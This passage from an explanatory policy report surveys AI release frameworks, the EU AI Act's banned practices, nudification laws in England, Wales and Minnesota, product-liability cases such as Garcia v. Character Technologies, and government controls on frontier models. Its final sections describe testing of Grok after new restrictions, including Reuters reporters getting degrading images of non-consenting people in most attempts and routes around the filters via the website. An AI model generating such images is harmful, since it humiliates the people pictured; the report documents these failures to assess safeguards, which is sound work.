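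Of the four companies, Meta came closest to a written rule against shipping, in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios in the framework, if it could not mitigate the risk. If a model would give significant help but not uniquely enable the scenario, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk.

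A model doesn't "uniquely" enable an attack, as Meta's definition requires, if people can already carry it out with something else, so a rival's earlier release could arguably move Meta's model out of the category. OpenAI has a similar test for rivals' releases, but in a separate clause.

### A limit for everyone

Both Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause and OpenAI's clause about rivals come from the fear that other developers won't stop. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a way to address this. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would move over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human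 control. This is a remarkable statement from the heads of a leading developer, though nothing in OpenAI's framework yet makes it binding.

The proposal needs a yardstick, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word of a test passage, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. (Models really work with tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

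*perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)*

If a model gives the right words in a four-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The model's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a company can compute easily while the model is still in training. Using it would avoid the trouble Anthropic had with its biology tests, and nobody would need to argue about whether a given browser counts as "hardened".

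Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection, which looks like the most serious, is that the proposed limit could steer developers towards large runs of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI counts among its highest-risk work. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put its computing power into reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI considers large runs high-risk because they combine advanced abilities with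 access to tools and networks.

Perplexity is also hard to use as a measure of how far a model exceeds people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues showed in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, and nobody thought those models were superhuman in any sense that mattered for safety. No perplexity score marks the point where danger begins, so companies would have to set limits by testing what models with a given score can do, and perplexity was supposed to replace such tests.

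None of this is an argument against having a shared limit. A limit based on several measures, including some hacking and research tasks that outsiders keep secret, would be harder to game. If several companies accepted such a limit and could check one another's compliance, Anthropic's main reason for abandoning its pause would be much weaker. But companies would also have to stop at the limit if their safeguards weren't ready, and so far they have tended to revise their rules at about that point.

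### What the frameworks leave out

An undressing app could have ten million victims and still fall outside OpenAI's framework, because it doesn't kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It would probably also fail the "net new" test, since a similar app, DeepNude, was already on sale in 2019. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly, so it fits poorly with the framework's emphasis on immediate harm. None of these frameworks would have stopped Meta's Instagram tool or Google's fake satellite pictures.

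OpenAI set a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention, and it handles lesser harms elsewhere. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework for the same reason. It now addresses persuasion risks through rules for its models' behaviour, bans on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that year.

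The lesser harms mostly fall under usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a company's models. These contain flat prohibitions of a kind that the frameworks mostly lack. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid, among other things:

- intimate images of people who haven't consented
- using someone's realistic likeness or voice without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is authentic
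- building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them
- scoring people on their social behaviour
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their personal traits or from profiling
- inferring people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons

Several of these limits match products whose harm is part of their purpose, or which cannot do what they promise. Anthropic's policy is stricter about sex and bars all sexually explicit material, including erotic chat. Anthropic would have to change that policy before Claude could have anything like the adult mode that OpenAI spent months considering. Google forbids content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allows some exceptions for educational, scientific and artistic work.

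Companion chatbots are harder to classify. When OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, where users could publish their own chatbots, its rules banned those dedicated to romantic companionship. Quartz found "girlfriend" bots in the store within days. More recently, OpenAI has relied on training. It says that Astra should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, and has trained it to refuse romantic roleplay with users it knows or predicts to be under 18. This training is a guardrail on a permitted product, and it depends partly on the same age prediction that OpenAI had planned to use for adult mode.

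A company's usage policy is weaker than its wording suggests, because it applies only to people who use the company's models. Undressing sites typically run on downloaded models, and a licence that forbids this use doesn't prevent it. A company that changes its rules, as OpenAI intended to do for erotica, also has to notify only its customers.

OpenAI's usage policy binds its customers, not the company itself. Customers who break the rules in apps built on its models can lose access. But when a company itself designs a feature that uses people's faces without asking, as Meta did with Muse Image, no customer has broken a rule, and the decision rests with the managers who wanted the feature.

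## What laws and courts forbid outright

Unlike a usage policy, a law can bind the company itself. Lawmakers can ban products that serve certain purposes, courts can make a company pay for a dangerous design after someone gets hurt, and governments can control when a developer releases a model. Only the bans based on purpose come close to forbidding a release outright, and most of them have conditions.

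### The practices in Article 5

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI practices outright in the EU, for both companies and public bodies. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and two on sexual images have applied since 2 December 2026. Some cover a type of product wherever anyone sells it, while others depend on the product's effect, its method or the setting where it is used.

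| Point | Banned practice | What the ban depends on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Distorting people's behaviour with subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Effect: significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| (b) | Distorting behaviour by exploiting age, disability or a person's social or economic situation | Effect: the same test of harm |
| (c) | Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits | Effect: disproportionate treatment, or bad treatment in an unrelated context |
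| (d) | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Method: only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Product concept |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions from biometric data | Setting: only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality | Product concept, with exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired data and for some police work |
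| (h) | Live facial recognition by police in public places | Setting: bans only the use, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Product concept, or inadequate safeguards |
| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | Product concept, or inadequate safeguards |

The ban on scraped face databases is the clearest case of built-in harm among the original eight bans. If a guardrail stopped the untargeted scraping, the company would have no such database to sell. The bans on manipulation cover techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so good intentions are no defence. But someone must show that significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and a chatbot that encourages dependence might meet that test with one group of users but not another.

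Whether the EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition can depend on whose emotions are tracked. According to guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, the ban stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban: doubts about the science, and the imbalance of power at work and in schools. The doubts would apply equally to customers, so the imbalance of power must explain why the ban treats employees differently.

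Critics object that vendors can avoid such narrow bans by redescribing the product. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, which leaves room for systems that watch for tired drivers, so a vendor could try to sell a boredom detector as a fatigue monitor. This problem is smaller than it looks, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's advertising and sales statements as well as its manual. The vendor would have to use the same description with customers, who want to know what they are buying. The ban on crime prediction has a real gap, because a tool that adds a suspect's location to their personality traits no longer relies "solely" on the traits. Lawmakers partly accepted this gap to protect ordinary police analysis.

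The guidelines settle only some of these questions. LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes that they are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

### How the EU banned undressing tools

The original list left out undressing apps, although one of them, DeepNude, had gone on sale five years before the Act took effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission left them out again when it proposed changes to the Act in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added a ban the following spring, after Grok users had made thousands of undressed pictures of real people.

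This is weaker evidence than it looks that lists of banned products go out of date quickly, because lawmakers had five years' notice of the technology. Once they decided to act, the ban took about nine months from the Council's position in March to its first day of application. The Act also requires the Commission to keep the list under review. Outdated lists should be amended regularly, and it would be odd to leave a known harm legal because the list won't cover future ones.

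The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans a provider from putting a system on the market in either of two cases:

1. Making the prohibited images is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

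These correspond closely to built-in harm and residual harm. A provider can't make an undressing app legal by improving its filter, because the only safeguard that would help is a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person pictured. A general image editor is legal if its filters are good enough.

According to the preamble, safeguards have to match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, allowing for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. The measures it lists include filters, refusal training, usage restrictions and cleaning of the training data. It sets no maximum miss rate. A jailbreak that works only once presumably doesn't produce a "reproducible" outcome, but a prompt that works every time and circulates on a forum probably does, and the provider then has to correct it.

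The preamble adds that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. Lawmakers separated the capability from the product concept, as Google could have done with its satellite pictures. The hard cases are models that anyone can download. Deleting a line of code to switch off the filter is hardly a significant modification, but training the model further on a collection of nude photographs might be. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

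Enforcement may be the weaker part. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. Large fines are also unlikely to deter an anonymous site with no office in Europe.

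### England and Wales, and Minnesota

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it a crime to build, modify, provide or offer to provide a tool for generating fake intimate images. The tool can be a program, a file or a service. Offenders face up to three years in prison, and directors and managers who consented to a company's offence are liable too.

The prosecution has to show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the maker supplied the tool for that use. It doesn't have to prove what the maker had in mind. A maker therefore can't easily avoid liability by calling the tool an "image editor", because a reasonable person can also consider the pictures on the front page.

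Ministers wrote in February that the offence would cover all such generators, whether or not people used them with consent (Hanson and Levitt, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). But under the Act as passed, makers have a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. The maker of an app with a thorough consent check might therefore avoid conviction. The offence extends only to England and Wales, according to the ministers' letter.

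MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota as the first US state to ban the technology outright, though Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of undressing services. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in effect since 1 August, prohibits the owner of a website or program from letting a user "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person in the picture can also sue.

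The Minnesota ban has no exception for consent or for a company that tried hard to prevent banned pictures. It exempts tools that require technical skill from the user, which protects traditional photo software. If a general AI editor let through 100 banned pictures a day in Minnesota, the company could owe up to $50 million a day, even if it blocked 99 percent of attempts.

| Product | EU | England and Wales | Minnesota |
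|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing app without a consent check | Banned | Crime | Banned |
| Undressing app with a reliable consent check | Allowed | Probably has a defence | Banned |
| General AI editor with strong filters | Allowed | Probably no crime | Penalty for each picture that gets through |
| General AI editor with weak filters | Banned if the result is reproducible | Depends on what a reasonable person would think it was for | Penalty for each picture that gets through |
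| Photo software that takes skill | Not covered unless it uses AI | Probably no crime | Exempt |

The EU text seems the best of the three for general editors, because it punishes a provider for weak safeguards rather than for every failure. The English offence is aimed more at dedicated tools. A company that offers an ordinary editor with a careless filter might escape it, since nobody would say it supplied the editor for undressing people. Minnesota's rule is the easiest to apply and gives companies the strongest incentive to improve their filters, but it also penalizes a careful company for a rare failure.

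The laws also differ in what counts as an intimate picture. The EU ban excludes partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, so it wouldn't reach most of the bikini edits that Grok's users made. Minnesota's law uses the definition of an intimate part from the state's sexual assault law, which includes the inner thigh, so a bikini edit might count. Read literally, the law could even cover a shop's tool for virtually trying on swimwear, even if the customer fully agreed to its use. But it covers only pictures so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part was the victim's. An operator could argue that a visible "AI-generated" label takes a picture outside the law, although a labelled picture can humiliate someone just as badly. Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring courts to ignore the label when they judge how realistic the body looks.

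### Whether the bans block research

A ban on generating a certain kind of image may also stop people from testing whether a model can generate it. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the EU ban but warned that it must not apply to legitimate uses. The AI Act's general rules already exempt systems developed solely for scientific research. They also exempt testing before a product goes on the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions.

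The risk is greatest for child sexual abuse material, because testers can't avoid it by finding a consenting subject. The EU preamble expressly permits red-teaming for this material where national law provides a defence. The UK has a separate offence, not yet in force in July, that also covers possessing a tool that generates such material. The UK government can permit approved organisations to hold such a tool for testing, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

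For pictures of adults, the English exemptions cover crime prevention, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, but not independent research as such. A researcher who only uses somebody else's tool isn't supplying it, so the gap mainly affects people who build or share tools for testing. Testers can also usually work with photographs of volunteers or images of people who don't exist. Using volunteers wouldn't help in Minnesota, where their consent makes no difference. A short exemption for safety testing would close the gap without helping any undressing site.

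### How courts judge a design

A US court can find a product's design defective even if no legislature foresaw the product. The rules are mostly state law made by judges. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, summarised them in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which is influential but binds a court only if the state adopts it.

Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement*, a product's design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person has to show what the maker should have built instead. The court then weighs the injuries that design would have prevented against its extra cost and any loss of usefulness.

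Suppose a sensor that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin adds $30 to the price and prevents one injury for every 10,000 saws, and the average injury costs $500,000. The expected benefit is $50 a saw, so leaving the sensor out looks unreasonable unless it makes the saw cut much worse. The numbers are invented, but the argument succeeded in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), where a federal appeals court upheld a $1.5 million verdict for a man who had injured his hand on a saw without such a sensor.

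An AI company's guardrails can serve as the alternative design. A plaintiff might argue that a chatbot should have had an age check, and the company would respond that a check costs money, creates privacy problems and wrongly shuts out some adults. This is roughly a trade-off between misses and false alarms, which a jury would weigh.

This test is hard to apply to a product with built-in harm, which may have no safer version that is still the same product. According to comment e to section 2, several courts have suggested that the injured person need not show an alternative if the design is so "manifestly unreasonable" that it combines great danger with very little social value. The comment's examples are an exploding novelty cigar and a toy gun that fires hard pellets.

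Whether a toy gun has a safer alternative depends on how broadly the product is described, as it does when an undressing app is called an "image editor". If the product is a toy gun, one that fires soft pellets or water is a reasonable alternative. If it is a *realistic* toy gun that fires hard pellets, there is no alternative, because buyers want the feature that injures children. The court may then decide that no sensible person who knew the facts would let a child use it. Under comment e, describing the product narrowly therefore doesn't protect the maker, because it removes the alternative design but also shows how little the product is worth.

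Courts rarely go this far. In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983), New Jersey's highest court held that a jury could find an above-ground swimming pool defective without proof of an alternative design. Four years later, the state's legislature limited that rule to products that are egregiously unsafe and have little or no use. Elsewhere, the *Restatement* says that courts have generally left decisions about widely used but dangerous products, such as alcohol and firearms, to legislatures. That makes sense, because a jury sees the person who was hurt but not the thousands who used the product safely.

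Undressing apps appear to fit comment e better than exploding cigars do, but product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. A woman whose classmate makes a fake nude of her may suffer badly without an injury that this law compensates. She would usually do better under a law written specifically to address such images. A new EU product liability directive is due to cover software and medically recognised psychological harm from 9 December 2026, which may narrow this gap in Europe.

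### A chatbot in court

The best-known test of these rules for AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 in February 2024, after months of talking with a role-play chatbot on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida, alleging among other things that the app was defectively designed.

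In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the case never reached a jury. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but not that it would win. Garcia also may not have needed to prove that an alternative design existed, because Florida's highest court declined in 2015 to require such proof.

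She could probably have offered one anyway. The company could have checked ages, barred romantic role-play with children, or interrupted a conversation when a user mentioned suicide. It ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, which suggests that a different design was feasible. (Courts generally don't accept a later safety change as proof that the earlier product was defective, but they may accept it as proof that the change was possible if the company denies that.)

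An argument under comment e would have been harder to make. A role-play chatbot for adults has millions of willing users, and a court would struggle to call its value negligible. The argument is stronger if the product is a romantic companion for a 14-year-old, because the attachment that brings the child back is also the source of the danger. But the company could eliminate that product by keeping children out, so the case looks more like one of inadequate guardrails than of a product nobody should build.

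Even if Garcia had won, the result would have been damages, not a ban. A company that loses often enough may withdraw the product, but only after people have been injured, and it may instead decide that paying damages is cheaper.

### Two state laws that do not forbid release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

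SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, also contained a ban: a large developer "shall not deploy" a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, sooner than California does.

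A real weakness of the ban on unreasonable risk was that a developer would have learned only afterwards, from a court, whether its risk was unreasonable, and there is no agreed way to measure such a risk in advance. But product liability also depends on the word "unreasonable", and manufacturers have worked under that standard for decades. The stronger objection was probably political, as companies lobbied hard against both bills.

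SB 53 gives legal force to a company's own promises. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing it without them could break the law. But the developer can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause from its policy and explained why, which is more or less the process SB 53 allows.

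### The legal basis of the June 2026 order

In June, the federal government came much closer to forbidding a release when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The headline summary of *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), a discussion by a former legal adviser to the State Department, uses the word "unprecedented".

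The order's likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on one company by letter, without writing a general rule. Its regulations also treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). That would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

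This basis is open to challenge. Fable 5 ran on servers under Anthropic's control, and users received its answers, not the model itself. The Commerce Department had earlier advised companies that letting a customer use a computer remotely is not in itself an export. The government could reply that some answers, such as a working exploit, are sensitive technology, but that argument would better justify controlling those answers than controlling the whole model. No court has settled the question in Anthropic's case, because the government lifted the controls within three weeks. A challenge would have been difficult anyway, since Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review of agency actions.

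The order against foreign users became, in effect, a ban on release because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company with reliable nationality checks could have kept serving Americans under the same order.

### Licensing without a licence

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The executive order stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

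Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway. He made the case in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and returned to it in October in the legal publication Lawfare (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The argument has roughly these steps:

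1. In June the government showed that it could remove a model from the market within hours.
2. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and OpenAI did so, though no order required it.
3. OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the government had approved.
4. A developer that expects the same treatment will seek approval first, whatever the framework is called.

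The last step is a prediction, but OpenAI's conduct supports it. According to Stratfor, the company said at the time that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", yet it agreed to the request. It probably saw some disadvantage in refusing.

Another explanation is that industry often accepts voluntary rules out of self-interest, as Just Security notes, and official approval might protect a developer if something later goes wrong. A developer that refuses a request breaks no law, whereas selling an unlicensed drug is illegal, so "licensing" describes the practice better than the law. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He mainly objects that the government has kept the framework secret since finalising it in August, leaving it unclear which models are covered. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called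 the process "almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS).

Secrecy matters because a government can misuse this power. Conner imagines an administration that gives early access to one political party but not the other, or delays a competitor of a company the president's family has invested in. He proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, developers must expect that the government can suspend their main products with little notice.

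A proper licensing law would face constitutional questions too. When US officials require permission before someone may speak or publish, courts demand clear standards, a quick decision and prompt judicial review, and the government has to justify a refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech but would build these protections into any licensing system. That seems sensible, since developers need clear rules and a quick answer even if the First Amendment doesn't apply.

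Some critics think such controls can't work at all while similar models are available elsewhere. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the quick reversal in June as a sign of this. But it also reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, so the reversal may equally show that the pressure worked. The critics' argument is much stronger for open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once the weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. A US licence requirement would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3 in China.

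The government's decisions in June and July were temporary, like most restrictions under the companies' own rules. GPT-5.6's broad launch was delayed by 12 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls for a process that can also end in a refusal to release a model. It argues that developers shouldn't decide alone what is safe enough, and points out that food and drug companies don't. Governments, academics and civil society groups would help set thresholds of intolerable risk, with a margin of safety, and a model that approached one might not be released.

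The comparison with drugs supports having an outside body decide, but is less useful on how it should decide. A drug regulator judges a product for a stated illness, using trials that count the patients who got better or worse. A general model has no single use to test, and Anthropic found its own biology thresholds too vague to apply. An outside body would face the same problem, though it would have less reason to resolve every doubt in favour of launching.

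## Grok and Sora after new restrictions

Most refusals to release an AI product are temporary, so it matters how the product behaves once it has new guardrails. Two disputes over AI images and videos of real people have gone on long enough to check this. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted its chatbot Grok in stages after people had used it to undress people in photographs. OpenAI tightened restrictions on its video app Sora in October 2025 after complaints about videos of public figures and the dead, and in March 2026 it announced that it would close the app.

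### What a good test needs

After adding guardrails, a company usually reports that the problem has shrunk. To find out whether it has, a tester needs five things:

- The same measure before and after. Nobody can learn much by comparing complaints in January with test results in March.
- A known number of attempts. Three forbidden pictures out of four requests are very different from three out of 3,000.
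- Every route to the feature, including the app, the website and any other product that runs on the same model.
- Determined users as well as ordinary ones. A plain request, made once, shows what most people will get, while a red team shows what a persistent abuser will get.
- A count of the harmless requests that the tool now refuses. Without it, a company could get a perfect score by switching the feature off.

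The number of harmful requests in a test matters even when the tool refuses them all. If it refuses 20 out of 20, its real miss rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives the upper limit with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 requests, all of them refused.

A fall in the harm that people see is also different from a fall in what the tool will do. The number of harmful pictures in public view is roughly

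*attempts × miss rate × share posted publicly*

and a company can reduce it without improving its filter. Suppose users ask a chatbot for 10,000 undressing pictures a day, and it makes 80 percent of them and posts every one in public. The company then starts charging for the public version, and nine in ten of these users move to a free private app with the same filter. The public now sees 800 pictures a day instead of 8,000, but the tool still makes 8,000.

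That fall would help, because putting a fake nude in the replies to a woman's own post is a particularly cruel way to humiliate her. But users would still get 7,200 new pictures a day, which they could send to the women's classmates or colleagues.

### From an edit button to a ban

The fullest chronology of the Grok case is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an inquiry under Canada's privacy law for businesses. People could use Grok's image tool by tagging the @Grok account under a post on X, opening the chatbot inside X, or using the separate Grok app or website. When tagged, @Grok replied in the thread with a picture that anyone there could see. Pictures from the chatbot and the separate app stayed private unless the user shared them.

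xAI had let users edit photos through the public account since about April 2025, and in July it introduced a model that was better at preserving the original face. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Within days, users were making undressed pictures of women and children in enormous numbers. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of them of children.

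The companies told the Commissioner that they had begun investigating on 28 December. They added restrictions in stages.

| Date | New restriction | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January 2026 | A filter on the public @Grok account, and a payment wall for its image tool | The separate app and website, free of charge |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing on X, even for paying users; regional blocks on generating such pictures where they are illegal | Much of the same editing on the website and app, according to testers |
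| By June | The website's main image tool for paying users only; better detection of requests to alter clothing | A limited number of pictures for free users in the website's chat |

The companies say the payment wall began on 8 January, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported it a day later. It was a weak guardrail against sexualized images. Henry Ajder, who has tracked sexual deepfakes for nearly a decade, told Fortune (2026) that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution". Having to pay might deter some people, but it mostly limits who can make the pictures rather than what the tool will make.

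TechSpot reports that Musk asked on X on the day of the ban, "Can anyone actually break Grok image moderation?" Several people could, perhaps partly because of the ban's limited scope. Matthews (2026) noted that X's announcement did not mention the separate Grok website. The companies later told the Commissioner that they had applied their preventive measures to all three routes on the day of the ban. If so, the measures worked much less well on the website.

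### Fewer undressed pictures in public

The best before-and-after figures come from AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms. Its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images that Grok's public account made between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people looked like women. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and it classified 2 percent of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger.

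AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that when the researchers looked again on 13 and 14 January, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent.

This is good evidence that something changed on the public account. The payment wall can't easily explain the fall in the share, because charging for every kind of picture reduces the total without necessarily changing the proportions. It would have lowered the share only if the people who refused to pay were keener on undressing pictures than the people who paid. The filter of 8 January probably caused much of the fall, although some users may have lost interest or moved to the website. The ban itself contributed little, since X announced it on the last day of the second sample.

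"Minimal attire" is an imperfect measure of harm because it counts images of imaginary people and of adults who edited their own photos, and it misses images that humiliate someone who is fully dressed. But AI Forensics used the same measure both times, so these flaws affect the estimated size of the problem more than the direction of the change.

In March, X told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that nobody outside the company knew the original total. By The New York Times' count, the account was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day at the peak, and half of that would still be 100,000 a day. The true number was probably much lower by March, but X's figure isn't enough to confirm that. xAI gave the Commissioner no figures on how well its measures worked in the separate app.

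### What Grok would still make

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK. They gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked it to put the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose, often adding that the person had not agreed.

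In the first round, between 14 and 16 January, Grok made the picture in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the picture was meant to degrade them. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok made the picture in 29 of 43 attempts.

The drop in the success rate from 82 to 67 percent may not mean that the filter improved. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that wide would still turn up by chance about one time in ten. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed the model or its policies. The test also lacks a true baseline from before the ban, because the first round began on the day X announced it.

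Many of the failures were not clear refusals. Grok produced no suitable picture in 24 attempts over the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a general error message, or made a picture of a different, apparently imaginary person. A user who gets an error message will often try again.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so their figures cover only milder requests. But they also made those requests easier to refuse by saying that the person pictured objected. Most people who want to humiliate a colleague won't mention that he objects, and a filter that misses requests containing that warning seems unlikely to catch theirs.

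Other journalists also found gaps, though they did not count their attempts. Staff at The Verge could still use free Grok accounts to undress real women in photos while in the UK, where the regional block was supposed to apply, TechSpot reports. Later, a Verge reporter found that Grok would readily undress pictures of him in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which did not even require an account (Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*). This suggests that xAI had aimed its fix at the kind of pictures in the news, which were mostly of women.

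Grok's website was more permissive than its public account. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics told WIRED in January that he could upload a photo of someone to the site and get back an image of them in a bikini, and that the site would also produce photorealistic nudity. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images from Grok's image tool that appeared to show minors, and it reported them to the French authorities.

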